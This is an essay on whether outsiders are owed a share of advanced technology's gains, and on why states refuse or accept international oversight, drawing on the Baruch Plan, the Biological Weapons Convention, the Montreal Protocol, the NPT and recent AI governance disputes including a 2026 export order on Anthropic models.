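People can be entitled to a share of the gains even if nobody has harmed them. The broadest case for this is by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Their central claim is that advanced technologies belong to the world, in the sense that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from them. They mean technologies that could transform many parts of life and do enormous good, as advanced AI might. People must actually receive the benefit, so it isn't enough to let a farmer buy a service that he can't afford or has no electricity to use. But it can reach them in any form, including free access, public services or money. (Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to do the sharing.)

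Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments and admit that each has limits. The argument from human rights starts with the Universal Declaration of 1948, in which governments recognised everyone's right to share in the benefits of science. If people need a technology to meet their basic needs and their own government can't provide it, the duty may pass to whoever controls it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that few people need AI for this yet, and that the claim no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met.

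The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Most people accept that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Advanced AI is extremely expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that sharing it requires only a small sacrifice compared with the possible gain. They grant that some philosophers think the absolute size of the sacrifice matters too. This objection is serious because people accepted the principle when it seemed to require very little, yet almost any sacrifice is small compared with a large enough gain.

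Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country. If this is unfair, those who were luckier may have a duty to use technology to reduce the difference. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people can agree about the unfairness and still deny that it creates a duty. Sending money might also be simpler, but they answer that rich countries are not sending enough, so other means matter more.

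Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue from what they call the global tree of knowledge. Nobody could build AI without centuries of mathematics, publicly funded science and the work of people all over the world, including the miners who dig up its raw materials. A company that profits from all this owes something in return. Nozick held that people owe nothing for benefits they merely happen to receive, but AI companies actively collect the knowledge they use. It is harder to say what these companies owe young children or remote islanders, who may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that since nobody can work out who contributed what, it is best to share with everyone. That is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it doesn't show that every person has a claim. They acknowledge that a fully universal claim may require the further idea that humanity owns the earth's resources in common.

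The last argument is that people who profit from the world economy and have the power to improve it should help to do so, because its rules are hard for anyone to escape and, the paper argues, unjust to poor countries. It accepts that this duty may fall first on wealthy governments, and that philosophers disagree about how much justice requires between countries. The argument also depends on the same disputed economics as Pogge's, whereas the argument from luck would hold whatever caused the inequality.

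Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't claim that any one of these arguments is decisive. They think the arguments together establish a strong but not absolute claim, and this seems right if the question is whether outsiders should get something. The arguments are much less helpful for deciding how much outsiders should get. A company could offer everyone a weak free chatbot and say it had met its obligation. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh require "something significant", but how much that is depends on many facts about need, contribution and what other people are doing.

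### Payment for bearing a risk

The paper briefly argues near the end that people exposed to a technology's risks may be owed payment. This argument deserves more space because it differs from the other five in ways that matter for dangerous technologies. It doesn't depend on poverty, so a Swiss person has as good a claim as a Malawian who faces the same danger. It applies even when the technology makes no money, as with a bomb. It also relies on what the state has done to people, so someone who denies any duty to help foreigners could still accept it.

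Compensating people for risk can also require much more money than giving them a share of the earnings. Suppose the hypothetical project, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, earns the developing state $10 trillion, and the state gives 5 per cent of this to people abroad. That is $500 billion, or about $66 for each of 7.6 billion outsiders. At the rate American regulators use, each would be due about $1,000 for the risk.

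Even full payment would not make the risk permissible. If the state could get the same gains more safely, the money does not justify the extra danger. A factory owner who gives his neighbours a share of the profits must still repair a leaking valve. The neighbours also haven't agreed to accept the risk for that payment, and some may not accept it for any amount. They receive a share of the profits only if the project succeeds, so the victims of a disaster would not receive one. The people of Bikini were supposed to benefit from world peace along with everyone else, but that did not make it acceptable to let fallout land on their neighbours.

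Sharing the gains still matters, because a project that gives outsiders nothing will usually fail Hansson's test of fair exchange. Sharing can remove that objection, but not the objection that the project is too dangerous.

### Inventors, incentives and the spread of danger

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that someone who builds a useful thing through skill and effort seems entitled to profit from it, and they note that the Universal Declaration also protects inventors' interests. They reject only the idea that an inventor may keep all the benefits. Their example is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The forceps could have saved women and babies who died during that time. It is hard to believe that the family's right to profit included a right to keep the forceps secret.

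A more practical objection is that inventors who must share what they earn may invent less, in which case outsiders will lose too. Volvo gave away the three-point seat belt in 1959 and went on selling cars, but a seat belt costs much less to develop than an advanced AI model. The paper relies on well-designed patents, funds and partnerships to balance sharing against incentives, but doesn't specify what the balance should be.

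For a dangerous technology, though, weaker incentives might protect outsiders. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners because they fear losing. If a promise to share the winnings lowered the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to about 33 per cent. The teams would have to believe the promise, and it wouldn't help much if they mainly feared domination.

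Sharing technology can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Reactors can endanger the people who receive them, too. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse sold the Philippines a nuclear plant, which never went into operation. The site was 14 kilometres from a volcano that American regulators would have classed as active. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the export without reviewing the danger to Filipinos. It said such a review was outside its powers, and the Philippine government did not want one.

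*State Responsibility for The Exportation Of Nuclear Power Technology* (D'Amato and Engel, 1988) argued that a country exporting a nuclear power plant has duties to the people who will live near it. The exporter must disclose any way in which the plant is less safe than those at home, and it must not export one below a minimum standard, even if the other government agrees to take it. The paper based these duties on human rights, which two governments can't sign away for the people who hold them. So a duty to share a technology doesn't require a state to hand over whatever another government asks for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly accept limits on sharing knowledge that people could use to do harm, and suggest providing services that pass on the benefits without the danger.

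### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's statement (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department acted under the ordinary regulations for sensitive exports (Dasgupta, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, while a much smaller group had access to Mythos 5 (Associated Press, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026). The company switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

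The concern was that users might bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for restricted cybersecurity work, such as finding weaknesses in software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Anthropic was losing business, so it had reason to play the problem down. The article describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

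The order did not clearly violate the claim to a share. Anthropic's other models remained available abroad, and nobody is entitled to the newest model in the week of its release. If foreigners could have used Fable 5 to attack hospitals, a suspension while the company repaired the safeguards would have protected people everywhere.

Drawing the line at nationality is harder to defend. The order left an American criminal free to use the models but barred a Peruvian doctor living in Boston. The government could reply that the attackers it fears most work for foreign states, and that it can prosecute Americans who misuse the models, but it can also prosecute foreigners who live in the United States. Since the weakness was in the safeguards, it would have made more sense to restrict the dangerous functions for everyone, or to check who was using them.

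Defenders also need to find weaknesses in software so they can repair them before an attacker gets in. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, American hospitals could have used the models for this while hospitals in Peru could not, though a stolen or misused model would endanger both. Hansson's test forbids this kind of one-sided exchange. A government worried about giving foreigners direct access could have let Anthropic run the model on a Peruvian hospital's software and send the hospital a list of repairs.

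## Why do states refuse outside oversight?

A government can share a technology's benefits on its own terms, but accepting oversight means giving an outside body some power over the work. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if such a body controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and proposed an alternative, which the United States rejected.

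### An owner for the world's uranium

The American offer began with a committee the State Department set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power authority in Tennessee. A group of consultants including Robert Oppenheimer had worked out a plan by March.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, concluded that a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors held no promise of adequate security. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended.

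The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and do all the dangerous work itself, including research on explosives. Countries could keep power stations and laboratories, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", a treatment the consultants wrongly believed would prevent anyone from making a bomb from it. Since no country could lawfully run its own uranium mine, finding one would be enough to show that somebody was cheating.

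The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have a warning and plants of their own. The consultants relied on this balance and on openness, an approach that Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts with immediate punishment.

The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation, but insisted that the Authority find and control the raw materials before the United States handed over its plants, stockpiles and bombs. They expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. They reassured their government that some of the plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be well placed if the plan collapsed. Soviet readers could have noticed the same advantage and been unhappy about it.

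### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to add punishments that no country could veto.

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block action under the UN Charter, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints the speech of June 14, 1946, in which Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving no time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs only once the control system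 was working and the punishments were in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's order of steps a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium at the start and the United States could then have withdrawn having given up very little. Baruch is only partly to blame, since Oppenheimer's group had also put raw materials first.

The argument over the formal veto was probably wasted effort. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and the veto would hardly matter. Other countries could still go to war. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates who had applauded the speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

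### The Soviet objections

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council, where the permanent members had a veto, would supervise. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm.

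Soviet diplomats had two good objections to Baruch's plan. One was that the Authority would decide by majority vote, and Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the majority belonged to the United States. The UN commission's vote on the plan supported this fear. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the commission adopted Baruch's proposals on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then died because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

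The other objection, which the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised in October 1946, was that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, had already made a similar point. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

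Stalin also disliked having foreign inspectors in the country, but he was willing to compromise on this in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of October 1946 in which a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet side seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would have had a veto. His approval doesn't show that he wanted an agreement, since he continued his crash programme to build a bomb throughout the talks.

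### The American objections

Baruch told the UN that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, because governments had tried simple renunciation before and it had failed. American officials also had a military reason for rejecting Gromyko's plan. The United States was sending its soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe, and OSTI's *international control* explains that the US government would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. A state can reasonably refuse to disarm first when it can only hope that its rival will follow.

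A less respectable American reason was that many officials believed the atomic monopoly gave them power in negotiations, and they expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the uranium to build a bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

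Groves said he would give up the bomb only when the world had outlawed war and could enforce the ban. He did not expect that to happen, so his condition was hard to distinguish from a plain refusal.

### Could any version have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and any agreement between the two governments might soon have broken down. The historians they draw on think that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

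This seems right for 1946, though there is less evidence of Soviet thinking than of American thinking. It is less certain for 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks before anyone had a bomb. Neither did. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so an early approach would have given away less than the two leaders feared, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded.

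Egypt, Mexico and Brazil were among the ten countries that voted for Baruch's proposals. They had as much to fear from an arms race as anyone, and for once they had a formal vote, but their votes had no effect unless the two governments that could build the weapons agreed.

### A democracy refuses

Democracies, as well as dictatorships like Stalin's, have refused inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans germ weapons but has no means of checking that anyone obeys. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1995 the members began to negotiate a protocol that would require governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and let inspectors visit them. The United States rejected these inspections in 2001.

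On July 25, 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that his government could not accept the draft, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger report that he also refused to support further negotiation on it.

Mahley's main objection to the biological weapons protocol was that it would not catch cheats. In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are few and easy to recognise, but almost any biological laboratory of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. Inspectors would therefore visit a nearly random sample of a nearly random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically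 possible and concluded that even those would not give useful information.

Mahley also wanted to protect secrets. The United States had the largest declared programme of defence against germ weapons, and visits might reveal its weak points. Companies could lose commercial secrets too, since the size of a production line can reveal how much a firm expects to sell. Rivals might make false accusations that a company could disprove only by letting inspectors in. He also complained that some countries wanted an end to export controls on biotechnology in return for accepting the protocol, and he doubted that the US Senate would ratify it.

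The Arms Control Association argued that the draft's confidentiality rules already protected American interests and called rejection "a stunning mistake". It had a point, since the negotiators had given the United States much of what it had asked for. But even with those rules, the inspections might still have found nothing, as Mahley claimed. That September The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials said the work was defensive and legal. But an inspector might have mistaken it for a weapons programme, so the government had reason to conceal this work as well as trade secrets.

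### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspection because the other side would see more than whether they are cheating. Governments usually say that they can't disarm because the other side would cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, since a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look.

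They show this with a model in which one state promises not to arm and another checks. Suppose that a secret attempt to arm has a chance p of succeeding before anyone notices. It costs k, and success is worth G to the cheat. If the attempt does not succeed, inspectors detect it with probability t. A state that arms or gets caught loses S, the benefits of the agreement. Leaving out the model's small discount for later gains, the state will keep its promise if

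[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 0.2 for p, 100 for G, 2 for k and 40 for S, the inspectors must detect at least 31 per cent of failed attempts. If satellites would detect only 10 per cent, the state has to let inspectors in.

Inspectors looking for cheating may also learn where a state's air defences are, and the state that sent them could use this in an attack. The inspected state therefore limits how much inspection it will accept. If it will accept at most a 20 per cent chance of cheating being detected and the other side needs at least 31 per cent, no agreement is acceptable to both. Distrust alone does not prevent a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model. They prove that if inspection exposed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however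 tempting it was to cheat.

Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing UN inspectors, and American officials assumed that he was hiding something. Recordings of his meetings, captured after the 2003 invasion, show that he and his officials were worried about the regime's safety. They had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact people plotting a coup. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam lived, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also organised his personal security.

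Democracies had similar fears between the world wars. The great powers limited their battleships by treaty without any inspectors, because nobody can build a battleship unnoticed. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain objected. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

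In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Much of this evidence comes from private discussions, which makes it more convincing than public speeches. A government that publicly calls inspectors spies may only want an excuse to refuse them, but Saddam had no reason to invent one for his own officials. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

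Zaidi and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to 1946. They find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to Stalin to threaten his country's existence. A neutral inspection body that reported only whether a state was complying would solve the problem in principle. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that neither could plant spies in it, which the Iraqi case has made harder.

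### What governments say about AI

No government has yet had to decide on a plan for AI as ambitious as the Baruch Plan. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 have been much weaker, and some governments have refused even those.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

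That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred cooperation between sovereign nations to management by bureaucrats. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The United States was willing to consider new checks on biology, which it had refused in 2001, but not a global authority over AI.

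In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint forty experts to a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel summarises published research and can't inspect anyone, so it doesn't put secrets at risk. The American objection must be about the UN's authority, or about what a harmless panel might lead to.

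China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation, he warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. This is a fair complaint, and most poorer countries share it. But the Chinese proposals are mainly about access, training and common standards, and none would let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials also stress respect for national sovereignty.

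China and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding statement on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted limits but feared falling behind rivals that ignored them. Most countries that have supported international governance of AI have no leading developer, so they have given up little by supporting it.

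### Complaints and refusals

The reasons that governments have given, or seem to have had, fall into six kinds. Some are complaints that a better agreement could answer.

| Reason | An example | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of secrets | Saddam's palaces; American germ defences | Narrower inspections, or instruments that reveal only a violation |
| Rivals may control the overseer | The Soviet Union in 1946 | Voting rules that neither side can dominate |
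| Others may cheat | Baruch on simple renunciation | Better detection, and concessions that both sides make in step |
| Free riding | A state that leaves restraint to others | Limits that take effect only when all the main developers join |
| Forgone advantage | The American atomic monopoly; Vance on AI | Payment for some of the loss |
| Objection to unelected authority | Kratsios at the UN | Narrow powers that elected legislatures approve |

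The complaints about secrets, control and cheating mostly concern safety and fairness. A state that makes them could sincerely accept its duties to outsiders and still reject a particular plan. In Wallace's card game, for example, the United States could have answered the complaint by revealing something of its own at the same stage.

Free riding is a separate reason for refusal. A government that considers only its own citizens will refuse any oversight whose burdens on the country outweigh their small share of the benefit, however much the rest of the world would gain. No inspection procedure can change this, because the state is refusing to accept a burden for the sake of outsiders.

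If one state would give up far more advantage than others by accepting oversight, that can be unfair, and the states could reasonably share the loss. But a state cannot fairly complain about losing profits that it could earn only by endangering other people.

The objection to unelected authority has some merit, since American voters can't dismiss a UN inspector. But Peruvians can't dismiss the American government either, and its decisions may affect them much more than an inspector would affect Americans. The United States also accepts such authority in some cases. Its Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the country has since let international inspectors into its chemical plants.

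Governments often have several reasons for refusing oversight and give the most respectable one, so their counterproposals are better evidence of what they want. In 2001 Mahley promised new ideas within months, and that November the United States proposed that each country make germ weapons a crime at home and that the UN investigate suspicious outbreaks. These proposals were useful but would have required very little of the United States. In December it asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate, and their conference broke up without agreement.

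## What has persuaded reluctant states to accept oversight?

Governments that refuse one kind of oversight often accept another. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 but later let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. The United States had already opened its chemical plants to inspectors when it refused to open its biology laboratories.

The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no authority above governments can enforce a treaty. A state is free not to join, and a member can usually leave by giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying and obeying than by leaving or cheating.

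### When joining pays

A government that is thinking of joining a treaty can compare what it would gain with what it would give up. Roughly, it joins if

R + S + T > A + E.

- R is the restraint by other states that it would lose by staying out.
- S is the value of the inducements, such as money or technology, that others offer it for joining.
- T is the penalties it avoids by joining.
- A is the advantage it gives up, such as a weapon or a cheap product.
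- E is its exposure to inspection, including any secrets that inspectors might take home.

Suppose that for one state R is 8, S is 3, T is 2, A is 10 and E is 5. It would gain 13 by joining and lose 15, so it refuses. If negotiators rewrite the inspection rules so that E falls to 2, the loss drops to 12 and the state joins without any extra payment or threat. But weaker inspections can make cheating easier, and a promise that nobody can check is worth less. If R fell from 8 to 6 as a result, the state would gain only 11 by joining and would refuse again.

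R is easy to overestimate, because it includes only the restraint that depends on this state's decision. Suppose ten countries can each cut a pollutant at a cost of 13, and each cut is worth 2 to every country. If all ten cut, each is 7 better off. But any one of them can leave, save 13 and still benefit from the other nine cuts, so a treaty of ten will not hold. A treaty of seven will hold, because if one country left, the other six would each be paying 13 for benefits of 12. They would stop cutting too, and the country that left would lose its gain of 1.

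Now suppose each cut is worth 5. Full cooperation would make every country 37 better off, but three countries are now enough to make cutting worthwhile, so a fourth can leave without fear that the others will stop, and only three stay in. Barrett concludes more generally that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it. Two rivals may restrain each other through R alone, but a treaty among many states usually needs inducements or penalties as well.

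### Penalties that somebody will impose

A treaty can have many members without achieving much. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to get states to join and comply, and also require them to change their behaviour substantially. Nearly every country joined the 1992 UN climate convention and all of them complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

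The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut emissions, but its main penalty was useless. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Each new target applied only to countries that agreed to it, so an offender could insist on one lenient enough to cancel the penalty. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its target, and the country later withdrew from the protocol.

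Penalties work better when another state has a reason to impose them. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on foreign steel, and the World Trade Organization found them illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European tariffs took effect. Relying too much on penalties may also be dangerous. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, point to some evidence from private contracts that outside coercion can reduce people's willingness to keep a bargain voluntarily.

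### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. After scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, rich countries were going to cut their use anyway, so a poor country that stayed out would still get most of the benefit. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) quotes an official of China's environment agency who expected the Chinese to "suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down, since they were a fifth of humanity. But he said the call for modernisation was so irresistible that China would keep making the chemicals.

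The Montreal Protocol threatened non-members with a ban on trade with members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Members had good reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise production would have moved to non-members, and members would have lost business without saving much ozone. Barrett reported in 2008 that members had never needed to impose the ban, since the threat was enough. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point at which so many countries had joined, and the market open to the rest had shrunk so much, that the rest had little choice but to join.

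In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano found that this threat divided the Chinese government. The ministry responsible for refrigerator factories wanted to join, because otherwise China could not export refrigerators containing CFCs to members. The chemical ministry was alarmed because most of the plants making the chemicals had only just opened, and the planning commission feared that joining would harm economic growth. A state's judgment about whether to join often combines the views of several ministries with different interests.

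The original treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. This reduced A, but not by enough for China or India, and it endangered everyone else. According to Pfluger, expected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four had kept to the treaty. Rich countries therefore had a strong reason to offer more.

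China's ministries agreed that it would not sign the Montreal Protocol without financial and technical help, and in 1989 its delegates proposed an international fund. The members set one up in London in 1990 to pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and they strengthened the treaty's promises on sharing technology. China joined in June 1991. India followed a year later with less enthusiasm. Two-thirds of the Indian users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government hardly knew how to find, and India feared depending on foreign companies for the substitutes. Pfluger concludes that the money, the technology and the threat to trade outweighed these worries.

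Zhao and Ortolano also think China wanted to look responsible, and that its environment agency saw a chance to gain power over other ministries. They relied heavily on interviews with officials, some from that agency, who had reason to describe China's motives kindly. But officials also told them less flattering things. Some ministries had an incentive to exaggerate how much of the chemicals their industries used, because higher figures could bring in more money from the fund. In 1996 China's production was 94 per cent above its own target. The agency had kept local inspectors out of the programme, and its data improved once it brought them in, from 1997. China met the treaty's first limit in 1999.

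By 2011 members had cut their total use of the chemicals by about 98 per cent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Foreigners had detected the cheating without entering a Chinese factory, so this form of verification added almost nothing to E.

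The treaty has 198 members, and 176 of them have accepted its 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons. These substitutes for CFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all of the 176 members have met their first targets. But KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between the emissions governments report for one of these gases, HFC-23, and the levels measured in the air.

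The inducements have also been less reliable than the threat, so a state that joins for money has to consider whether donors will keep paying after it joins. Zhao and Ortolano report that the fund was nearly $10 million short for approved projects in December 1994, and that some experts thought rich countries had slowed their payments once poor ones had joined. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. During the talks in Kigali in November 2026, allAfrica reported that the treaty's expert panel estimated the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three years. Governments agreed on $695 million, but allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is carried over.

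### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, these members have a right to civil nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers have promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

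For most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the largest gain was probably their neighbours' restraint. A country without a bomb is safer if its neighbours have none, and each neighbour was likely to stay out of the treaty if that country did. Access to civil nuclear technology was another inducement. So was American military protection, which the treaty doesn't mention but which made it much easier for West Germany and Japan to give up the option of a bomb.

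Both countries had growing nuclear industries and worried that inspectors might learn commercial secrets, while American and British competitors would have no inspectors at all. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the agency, apart from those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers were meant to share the nuisance of inspection rather than to expose secret bomb programmes, since the United States and Britain already had bombs. The agreements took effect only in 1978 for Britain and 1980 for the United States, and the agency has chosen to inspect just a few of the plants.

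Negotiators also limited what inspectors could see. Under the standard agreement drawn up in the early 1970s, routine visits concentrate on "strategic points" where inspectors can measure the flow of nuclear material. A government may object to particular inspectors, and the agency has to protect commercial secrets.

The limits that made the treaty easier to join also made it easier to break. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb programme in other buildings on the same site. The world learned how far the scientists had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement giving inspectors wider access, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states accepted closer inspection after seeing what inspectors could miss under the old rules, though a state can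 still refuse the agreement and remain in the treaty.

About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, since alliances also helped and many countries never wanted a bomb. South Africa, the most striking success, built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991, although by then the end of the Cold War and of apartheid had removed most of its reasons for having them.

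India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to sell India civil nuclear technology anyway, which gave it much of what other states had received for joining. The treaty also requires only three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

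Ukraine's experience is a warning about promises of safety. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had well over a thousand long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine gave them up and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine probably couldn't have kept usable weapons, but a government considering a similar offer will still notice that Russia broke its promise.

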